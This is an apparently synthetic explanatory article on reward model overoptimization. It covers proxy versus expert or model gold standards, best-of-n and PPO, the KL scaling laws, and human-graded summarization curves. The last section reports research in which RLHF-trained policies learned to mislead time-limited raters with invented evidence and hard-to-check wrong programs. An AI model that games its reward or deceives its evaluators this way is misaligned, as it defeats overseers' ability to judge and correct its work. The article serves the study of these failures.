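# Measuring reward model overoptimization with domain experts as the gold standard

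## Proxy scores, expert judgment and the gap between them

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that can occur when developers use an automatic score to improve a language model. The score stands in for human judgment because people cannot grade every output that training produces. Raising the score usually improves the outputs at first, but beyond some point they get worse even as the score keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

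Observing overoptimization requires a second judgment of the same outputs that played no part in the optimization. The policy is the language model whose outputs the developer wants to improve. The proxy is the score that the developer optimizes. It often comes from a reward model, which learns to predict which outputs people prefer, but it can also come from a learned quality metric or a model judge, which is a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. The gold standard is the judgment that the experiment treats as true quality. It can come from a larger model, paid labelers, or domain experts. Domain experts are people with professional training or a proven record in the field of the output, such as clinicians who grade medical advice. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* makes the same distinction mathematically, between a true objective and a proxy objective.

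### How a reward model learns from comparisons

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-step procedure. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then learns to write outputs that get high scores from the reward model. Developers can repeat the cycle with new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs.

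The reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. Training ties that number to the labelers' choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the labeler is equally likely to pick either one. A one-point lead gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of being picked, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. For each pair in the data, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice. With a two-point lead, the loss is 0.13 if the labeler picked the higher-scored answer and 2.13 if the labeler picked the other. Confident mistakes therefore produce a large loss,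 and training shifts the scores to avoid them.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A raw score of 2.4 therefore means nothing without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements, and adds that the choice of pairs limits what the model can learn. If every rejected answer in the data is obviously bad, the reward model may learn to judge format and miss subtle differences in truthfulness.

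### Two ways to optimize against the proxy

Best-of-n sampling is the simpler method. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, so all the optimization comes from the selection, and a larger n makes it stronger.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. It writes an answer, the proxy scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This happens over many small steps. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each step can move the policy. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward:

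reward = r − β × ln(probability of the answer under the new policy / its probability under the original policy)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

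### Measuring optimization strength

Studying overoptimization requires a measure of how much optimization has been applied. For best-of-n this can be n, and for reinforcement learning it can be the number of training steps. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) works for both methods because it measures how far the optimized distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. It is the average, over answers sampled from the optimized distribution, of the natural logarithm of each answer's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the original policy. The unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. At one nat, answers sampled from the optimized policy are, on geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable as they were under the original policy.

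Best-of-n has a convenient formula for this, which Stiennon and colleagues already used in 2020:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Every possible answer to a prompt has a percentile u, between 0 and 1, when ranked by proxy score. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so its percentile has density 1. The chance that all n samples fall below u is uⁿ, so the percentile of the highest-scoring sample has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the highest-scoring sample, ln u averages −1/n, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

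Best-of-4 sampling comes to about 0.64 nats, best-of-64 to 3.17 and best-of-1,024 to 5.93. Once n is large, each doubling adds roughly 0.69 nats, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers per prompt. The formula doesn't include the quality of the proxy, so best-of-64 gets the same figure with a superb reward model as with a nearly useless one.

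Later theory treats the formula as an upper bound because its derivation assumes that no answer is sampled twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where answers do repeat. If a policy can give only two answers, each half of the time, selection can at most return the better one every time. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as the developer draws more samples. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one. At n = 1,024, that means the most likely answer has a probability well under one in a million. Long texts will normally meet this condition, but one-word answers will not.

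KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing different optimization methods, though it works well within a single method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, note that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect. A policy can drift in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and barely increase it.

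### Four answers to one question

An invented example shows how a proxy score can differ from an expert's grade. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to use for a sore knee. The policy writes four answers, a reward model scores them, and a clinical pharmacist grades them from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Content | Proxy score | Expert's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Long and reassuring; rules out ibuprofen, recommends paracetamol, and states that paracetamol never affects warfarin | 2.4 | 4 |
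| B | Plainer; same advice, but warns that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin and suggests an extra blood test | 1.8 | 9 |
| C | Two sentences: no ibuprofen, ask a pharmacist | 0.9 | 6 |
| D | Recommends ibuprofen with food | −0.7 | 1 |

Best-of-4 returns answer A, which the pharmacist ranks third. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead of 0.6 over B predicts that 65% of labelers would prefer A. That may well be right, because A looks more helpful to a reader who doesn't know pharmacology, and its false statement about paracetamol looks like useful detail.

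Weaker selection gives a different picture. Suppose the developer draws only some of the four answers at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Averaging over every possible draw gives these results:

| Answers drawn | Average proxy score of the winner | Average expert's grade of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 4.00 |

The proxy score rises all the way down the table. The expert's grade rises and then falls, because the reward model is accurate enough to reject D but not to choose between A and B. Light selection mostly removes D, while heavy selection returns A, which contains an error, nearly every time. The last column is a small example of an overoptimization curve, which plots gold-standard quality against optimization strength. Real experiments reuse samples in much the same way. Gao and colleagues estimate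 the results for every smaller n from the pool they drew for the largest.

Experts often compare outputs in pairs instead of grading them, and the usual summary is then the win rate, the share of comparisons in which one system's output beats another's. Answer A's win rate against the other three is 100% on the proxy's scores and 33% on the pharmacist's grades. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can beat a fresh sample from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4 and 98.5% for n = 64. When ties are rare, the win rate on the proxy's own scores will be close to that limit whether or not the scores track quality. A pharmacist who picked the best of four answers by hand could not exceed 80% by her own judgment either, so an expert win rate of 70% at n = 4 would be a strong result.

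### What an expert check can find

As the developer optimizes harder against the proxy, quality under the gold standard can rise, level off, or fall. Transfer is the share of the proxy's gain that appears under the gold standard. It is almost always imperfect, which need not be alarming. Gao and colleagues analyze the simplest case, where the proxy equals true quality plus independent random error. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for errors that happen to raise the score, in proportion to their variances. If the two variances are equal, a gain of two points on the proxy brings one point of real quality. If the error has three times the variance, it brings half a point. Under the assumptions of this case (normally distributed quality, and error that is either normal or very small), more optimization always increases quality, so the developer has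 no reason to stop even though quality rises less than the proxy score.

A plateau means that further selection no longer improves the answers. This can happen when the proxy rewards a feature that merely accompanies quality. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Once the uninformative answers are gone, choosing the longest of the rest yields longer answers but not better ones.

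Overoptimization proper is the fall in actual performance. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe it as a period of real improvement after which performance begins to regress, even though the proxy score keeps rising. Plain random error of the kind above cannot produce this pattern. Gao and colleagues, who also fitted formulas to the resulting curves, favor the explanation that strong optimization pushes outputs outside the range the reward model saw in training, where the link between score and quality weakens. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimized policy improves on the proxy even for new prompts, but the proxy does not quite measure the intended quality.

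Telling these results apart requires gold-standard judgments at several optimization strengths, because a single before-and-after comparison can show whether optimization helped or hurt overall but not whether quality had already passed its peak. In the warfarin example, an experimenter who looked only at one draw and three draws would see the grade rise from 5.00 to 5.25 and report a modest gain with weak transfer, missing the peak at two draws and the decline after it.

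The choice of judge matters most when ordinary raters cannot see the errors in the output. A proxy score can be wrong because the reward model misjudges what labelers prefer or because labelers prefer the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Gao and colleagues list labelers who choose what only appears to match their intent as a separate source of overoptimization, which their own experiments leave out. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. When the gold standard comes from the same kind of people who labeled the training data, it misses the same errors. Raters without medical training would probably put answer A first, as the reward model did, and the curve in the table would rise to the end. The pharmacist, however, knows that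 paracetamol can interact with warfarin. Experts also disagree with one another and make mistakes, but they are the raters with a real chance of noticing a false premise or a wrong dose in a fluent answer.

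## A large reward model as the judge of true quality

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from an experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a large reward model, not people, judged the optimized answers. In 2023, Coste and colleagues called it the only systematic study of overoptimization in language models. An expert study replaces the large reward model with domain experts and keeps much of the rest of the design.

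### The experiment

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard, treating its scores as the truth. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early language model tuned to follow written instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer the gold model scored higher became the preferred one. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

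They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO. The largest best-of-n run drew 60,000 answers per prompt. Nearly all the PPO runs used no KL penalty. To make the curves comparable, they shifted the scores so that the original policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gain of 1.0 in gold score therefore means a gain of one standard deviation.

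They left people out because human judgments would have required too many labels. Estimating how often people prefer one set of answers to another takes many comparisons, and detecting small differences takes more. Fitting a curve requires such an estimate at many optimization strengths. With 2,500 independent comparisons, the win rate at just one point on one curve would still have a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points.

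### The two fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple formula if the horizontal axis is the square root of the KL divergence, which they call d. R is the gain in gold score over the original policy:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b are positive numbers fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall.

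The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is where ln d = a/b − 1. At that point the bracket in the formula, a − b·ln d, equals b, so the height of the peak is b·d.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at | d = a/(2b) | d = exp(a/b − 1) |
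| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·d, with d at the peak |
| Gain back to zero at | d = a/b | d = exp(a/b) |

(One figure caption in the original gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at e², or about 7.4, times the value at its own peak.

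The decline after the peak can be gentle. With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n is 0.74 at n = 6 and peaks at 1.00 at 4 nats, or roughly n = 150. It then falls only to 0.95 at n = 1,000, and to 0.66 at n = 60,000. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 answers per prompt would have to detect a fall of 0.05 standard deviations.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. It still fitted when they later extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which cannot be right. They kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

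Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak from proxy size. Proxies of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and so gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have done.

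### Why random error cannot explain the fall

Random error accounts for part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after an earlier classification of the ways in which Goodhart's law operates. Let X be the gold score and Z the independent error, so that the proxy score is X + Z. The expected gold score of an answer with a known proxy score is then

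mean of X + (proxy score − mean of X − mean of Z) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of X from X + Z, which is the covariance of X with X + Z divided by the variance of X + Z. Because the error Z is independent of the quality X, the covariance is Var(X) and the variance is Var(X) + Var(Z). The formula assumes that quality is normally distributed and that the error is either normally distributed or very small.

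More error flattens this slope but can't make it negative, so the gold score must rise with the proxy score. Because the measured curves turned down, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors broke these assumptions or something else caused the decline. They attributed the amount by which a falls short of the slope of the proxy's own curve to random error, and most of b to answers unlike the proxy's training data.

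Later theory has worked out which errors could, by themselves, make true quality level off or fall. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) considers a proxy that adds independent error to a true quality with upper and lower limits. With normally distributed errors, best-of-n keeps improving. With errors whose tails shrink only exponentially, it reaches a plateau. With heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common, quality eventually falls back to that of an unselected answer, because an enormous score then almost certainly comes from an enormous error, however good or bad the answer is. In simulations of up to 512 answers, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear downturn at every level of correlation between proxy and quality. Errors from the same family with less heavy tails produced none, because their downturn comes only beyond 512 answers.

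Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had already proved a similar difference between light and heavy tails. They also found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly close to normally distributed. This makes heavy-tailed noise a less likely cause, though the evidence is indirect because they could observe only the scores, not the errors.

Errors that depend on quality are a better candidate. *Whether or Where?* contains a proof that even normal errors can push best-of-n below random choice if they vary most among poor answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) has a formula for the simplest version, in which every answer is right or wrong and each group's proxy scores are normal. Right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. The best wrong answer catches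 up with the best right one at roughly

n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the turning point comes at about 260 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it comes at about 3,000. A small change in how badly the proxy misjudges wrong answers can therefore move the turning point from an ordinary sampling budget to one that few developers would pay for. The proxy made this kind of error in the warfarin example, where the false statement about paracetamol both made the answer wrong and raised its score.

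### What the gold model cannot detect

All the models in the experiment started from OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 series, so the gold model and the proxies share an architecture and pretraining data. They probably share some mistakes too. If both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will improve on both scores. Gao and colleagues say the results might not carry over to real settings partly because the reward models are correlated. The proxies also had an easier task than usual, because they were trained to match the judgments of a similar network.

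The gold model's labels were unrealistically clean, because the answer it preferred always won, however slight the preference. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75% among human annotators, so they repeated the experiment with a random quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. With clean labels, averaging the scores of five proxies was enough to prevent overoptimization in best-of-n. With noisy labels, only more cautious ways of combining the scores still worked, such as taking the lowest. Random errors are still a crude imitation of human disagreement, since experts tend to disagree on the hard cases.

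A more basic problem is that the experiment counts the gold model's own mistakes as quality. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy picked "A sponge", which is correct and has a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picked an explanation of how potholes let in water and damage vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. The experiment therefore rates the pothole answer above the correct one, and a person grading the same list would have produced a different curve. One riddle doesn't show how often this happens, and Gao and colleagues note that single questions are much noisier than averages.

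Synthetic curves may look better or worse than they should. Shared mistakes and clean labels tend to make them look too good. But the gold model is also a trained network with a limited range, and 60,000 draws may turn up answers that fall outside its range as well as the proxy's. Some of the measured decline could therefore be the gold model's error, and measuring how much would require another judge.

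### The case for a synthetic judge

The first advantage is speed. Coste and colleagues drew 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in total. Generating these answers and scoring them with both models took about 700 hours on one A100, a data-center graphics processor. At a minute per answer, a person would need about 208,000 hours to grade them all, or about a century of full-time work. An expert study can work with a small fraction of these grades, but it then has to fit the same formulas to far fewer and noisier points.

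A fixed model also gives the same answer the same score a year later, while people get tired or change their minds about what they are looking for. This made the test at 60,000 answers possible, because the standard had not changed since the authors chose their formula. Using a fixed model also lets other researchers repeat the work. Coste and colleagues reproduced the main pattern with openly available models and a different gold model of 7 billion parameters.

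The best argument for the design is that it isolates one cause of the gap between the proxy and gold curves. The gold model both labels the training data and judges the results, so any gap must come from the proxy's failure to learn the gold model's preferences. In an expert study, the labelers' misjudgments can also widen the gap. A synthetic curve shows how much damage the proxy's failure can do alone, and researchers can compare an expert curve with it.

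### Revisions since 2022

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence.

The best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean. A KL budget of K allows about as much selection as picking the best of e^K answers, which limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. This explains why the earlier curves at first rise linearly in d. The training data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. Even a perfect learner could do no better than pick the best of those answers,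 a gain that grows with √(ln M). The smaller of the two limits applies, so optimizing much beyond K = ln M adds divergence that the data doesn't support.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets and the plain logarithm of M explained 99.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rule did fit better than the plain logarithm for the two larger proxies with clean labels. With noisy labels, the rule explained only around 95% or 96% of the variation, and the plain logarithm fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The evidence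 for slow, logarithmic growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the square root. The rule also describes only the height of the peak, and the theory behind it does not predict how steeply quality falls afterwards. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

That slow growth is discouraging for anyone paying experts to label data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

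A second line of work concerns which of the proxy's errors matter. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors among the best answers cause nearly all the damage. In the idealized solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the new probability of an answer is its old probability multiplied by an exponential function of its proxy score. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, the top tenth of answers receives 63% of the probability, at a KL divergence of only 1.3 nats from the original policy. The proxy's scores for the bottom half therefore hardly matter.

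The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, as two flawed proxies show. One ranks the worse half of all answers correctly and the better half in reverse order, while the other ranks the better half correctly and reverses the worse half. Each gets exactly 75% of random pairs right, so a standard accuracy test could not tell them apart. The table shows how often the answer each proxy selects is truly better than a fresh sample from the original policy.

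| n | Perfect proxy | Better half reversed | Worse half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 65.6% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 55.9% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 51.5% | 98.5% |

The first flawed proxy produces a typical overoptimization curve, in which quality peaks when selecting from three or four answers and then falls back to chance. The second performs almost as well as a perfect proxy. Real proxies are messier, but the example shows why a reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its behavior under heavy selection. At n = 64, nearly half of selected answers come from the top 1% by proxy score.

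Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria that a model judge checks. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, then refined them by comparing pairs of very strong answers and adding criteria to tell them apart. On pairs of stronger answers, refinement raised agreement with the gold standard from 40.3% to 47.9% (ties counted as errors, so scores below half are possible). In medical training, it raised the policy's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. In longer runs, the initial rubrics led to an early peak and a rapid decline. The refined rubrics delayed the decline but did not prevent it. But GPT-4.1 was also the judge behind the agreement figures and win rates. The experiment therefore keeps the main weakness of the 2022 design, since any medical misconception in the rubrics could also be in the verdicts.

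Gui and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, instead of a model as the gold standard. They found few cases in which learned reward models made best-of-n choose badly at the top of the ranking, all of them in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with 256 answers each, no curve had a statistically supported downturn as long as the reward model was given the question as well as the answer. This looks milder than the 2022 result, but the range is much shorter. The main comparison used public sets of 32 answers per prompt, or 2.5 nats, and 256 answers correspond to 4.5 nats. The longest run by Gao and colleagues reached 10 nats, so a decline beyond the tested range remains possible.

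## Summaries graded by trained labelers

Two years before Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the judge, Stiennon and colleagues plotted an overoptimization curve from human judgments. Their policies were GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, small by current standards, trained to summarize Reddit posts. Each poster had also written a short summary, which served as the reference. The measure of quality was the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred the policy's summary to the reference, so a policy that summarized as well as the posters would score 50%.

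### How the labelers learned the standard

The labelers came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labeling companies. They began with paid training on a shared set of summaries, and the researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before reading a post, a labeler wrote down what each of its two summaries seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice once the reader knows what the post says. The labeler then read the post and marked a preference between the summaries on a nine-point scale.

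Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers to match the researchers' own judgment, which they treated as the ground truth. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Agreement among researchers reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. To check whether the labelers' criteria drifted over the months, the team included comparisons between an unoptimized policy and the reference summaries in most batches. The preference rate stayed roughly constant.

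### The curve and its far end

The curve comes from an early reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies against it with PPO and varied the optimization strength through the KL penalty coefficient β. They list three such policies in their appendix but don't say whether these are points on the curve. The policies' KL divergences from the original policy were 3.8 nats at β = 0.10, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19.0 nats at 0.05. The experiment also included a policy at 250 nats. By the usual formula, best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples per post to reach that divergence.

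Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. Under stronger optimization, their actual preferences fell further and further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became anticorrelated, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse. The paper shows this result in a graph, but its text doesn't give the height of the peak, the size of the fall, or the number of comparisons behind each point. The curve is therefore better evidence for the shape of overoptimization than for its size. The appendix gives some idea of the likely precision. The training data for the next reward model included 208 comparisons between the 19-nat policy and the references, enough to estimate a win rate to within about seven percentage points.

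The flaws in the policy's summaries at 250 nats were obvious even without training. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". A summary of a post about a broken refrigerator also contained "stubbornly postponees", and many of the printed samples end with "pls halp". The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts.

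The pleas for help may have come from a small error found in tests of the final reward models. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships or dating, where people usually want advice. The researchers took summaries from a part of Reddit where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model gave the higher score to the version with the added question 66% of the time. Such an error has little effect under light optimization, but heavy optimization pushes the policy toward adding a plea to every summary.

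The label counts also support the explanation that Gao and colleagues later favored, in which optimization pushes outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. The most heavily optimized summaries in this reward model's data came from best-of-63 (3.2 nats) and from a PPO policy at 1.8 nats, so its scores at 250 nats were extrapolations from ordinary prose. For their final reward models, the researchers added about 8,300 comparisons of summary pairs from the 9.4-nat policy or from the 19-nat policy. The smaller of the final policies ended 18 nats from its starting point, and labelers preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time. A policy can evidently move that far and still write good summaries when the reward model has been trained on similar outputs.

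### Best-of-n and the labelers' agreement

Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, a KL divergence of 6.6 nats. They compared three reward models with ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower preference rate, then declined much faster than with the reward models. Overoptimization therefore also occurs with metrics that aren't learned, and in this test the learned ones were more robust.

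Labelers found the best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good at the same average reward. At that reward, PPO had moved further from the original policy in KL divergence, as it did in Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment.

Optimization also made the summaries harder to judge. The table shows how often two labelers agreed on a pair of summaries by the same policy, and how often the larger reward model and ROUGE each agreed with a labeler.

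| Policy that wrote both summaries | Two labelers | Reward model and labeler | ROUGE and labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, unoptimized | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, unoptimized | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7 billion parameters, optimized | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

After optimization, the reward model agreed less often with the labelers, and the labelers agreed less often with one another. The estimate of agreement between labelers has a standard error of six points. Once the obviously bad summaries are gone, the remaining differences are small and people weigh them differently. The reward model still matched a labeler about as often as a second labeler did, so its lower agreement isn't clear evidence that the proxy failed. ROUGE did no better than chance.

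### Two successors

*WebGPT* (2021) extended the method to a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser. Contractors supplied both the demonstrations and the comparisons for its training, and people also judged answers chosen by best-of-n. Its answers are harder to judge than summaries, because a labeler can check a summary against the post, but an answer to an open question may have an omission that only someone who knows the subject would notice.

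*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. This is expected near the starting point, because when training shifts the policy by a small amount ε, the average reward changes in proportion to ε and the divergence grows in proportion to ε². The change in reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, which Gao and colleagues later used as their horizontal axis. This relation describes only the proxy, not human preference. Bai and colleagues also updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Like the extra comparisons in the summarization project, this kept the proxy's training data close to what the current policy was writing.

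### Errors that count as quality

In the summarization experiment, the people who judged the policies came from the same pool, and had the same training, as those whose choices had trained the proxy. This limits what their curve can reveal. The scores can be split roughly as follows:

proxy score = true quality + labelers' shared error + proxy's own error

labelers' grade = true quality + labelers' shared error

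The proxy score and the labelers' grade differ by the proxy's own error, because the error they share cancels out. Suppose that optimization lowers true quality by one point, raises the shared error by two and raises the proxy's own error by three. The proxy score then rises by four points and the labelers' grade by one. Researchers would report weak transfer even though true quality had fallen.

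A preference for length is one example. The optimized policies of Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries, and labelers liked them. Adjusting for length lowered the policies' preference rates by about five points, to around 65% for the larger policy. The reward model favored length more strongly than people did. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63% to 66% of the time (the text and the appendix differ slightly). On the labelers' curve, the reward model's extra preference for length counts as error, while the preference it shares with labelers counts as quality. It is debatable whether the shared preference should count as quality, because a longer summary can also cover more of the post.

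A majority of labelers can also prefer an inaccurate summary. In one example, a bride-to-be was anxious that trying on wedding dresses would make her cry about her absent mother. One summary described her as having doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not expressed. The other was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example because it was difficult, so it doesn't show how often such votes occur.

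Adding more labelers reduces only some of the error. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% because individual mistakes partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct a misconception that all three share.

The researchers taught the labelers a standard and kept those who applied it as the researchers did. A domain expert's standard comes from professional training and practice outside the experiment, so an expert can contradict both the labelers and the researchers. The proxy was not trained on an expert's mistakes, so a policy has less opportunity to learn to exploit them. The distinction between labelers and experts hardly matters for Reddit posts, because a judge needs only the post and the summary. Stiennon and colleagues doubted that researchers' labels would be a suitable gold standard for more complex tasks, but they were concerned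 about disagreements over values and proposed involving the groups that a system affects.

### When raters approve more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured shared errors directly, using tasks with known answers. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for the training procedure Stiennon and colleagues used. In the first task, a policy answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem. Several readers with no time limit determined the correct choices, and a program counted as correct if it passed every test (34 on average).

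The raters were competent but had little time. Thirty-five native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The raters judged outputs from before and after training on 250 problems in each task, without knowing which policy had written each output.

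Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering policy twice, once against a reward model built for the task and once against a general one built from users' votes on chatbot answers. For programming, they chose as the proxy whether a program passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on about two simple tests per program. The raters' verdicts then correlated more closely with this proxy (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49), so the raters and the proxy tended to miss the same errors.

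| Training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. The last column gives the false positive rate on problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training. After training with the task-specific reward model, the raters were wrong more than half the time. They spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness does not explain the result. Wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test a rater tried. Wrong answers about the passages came with more convincing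 invented evidence.

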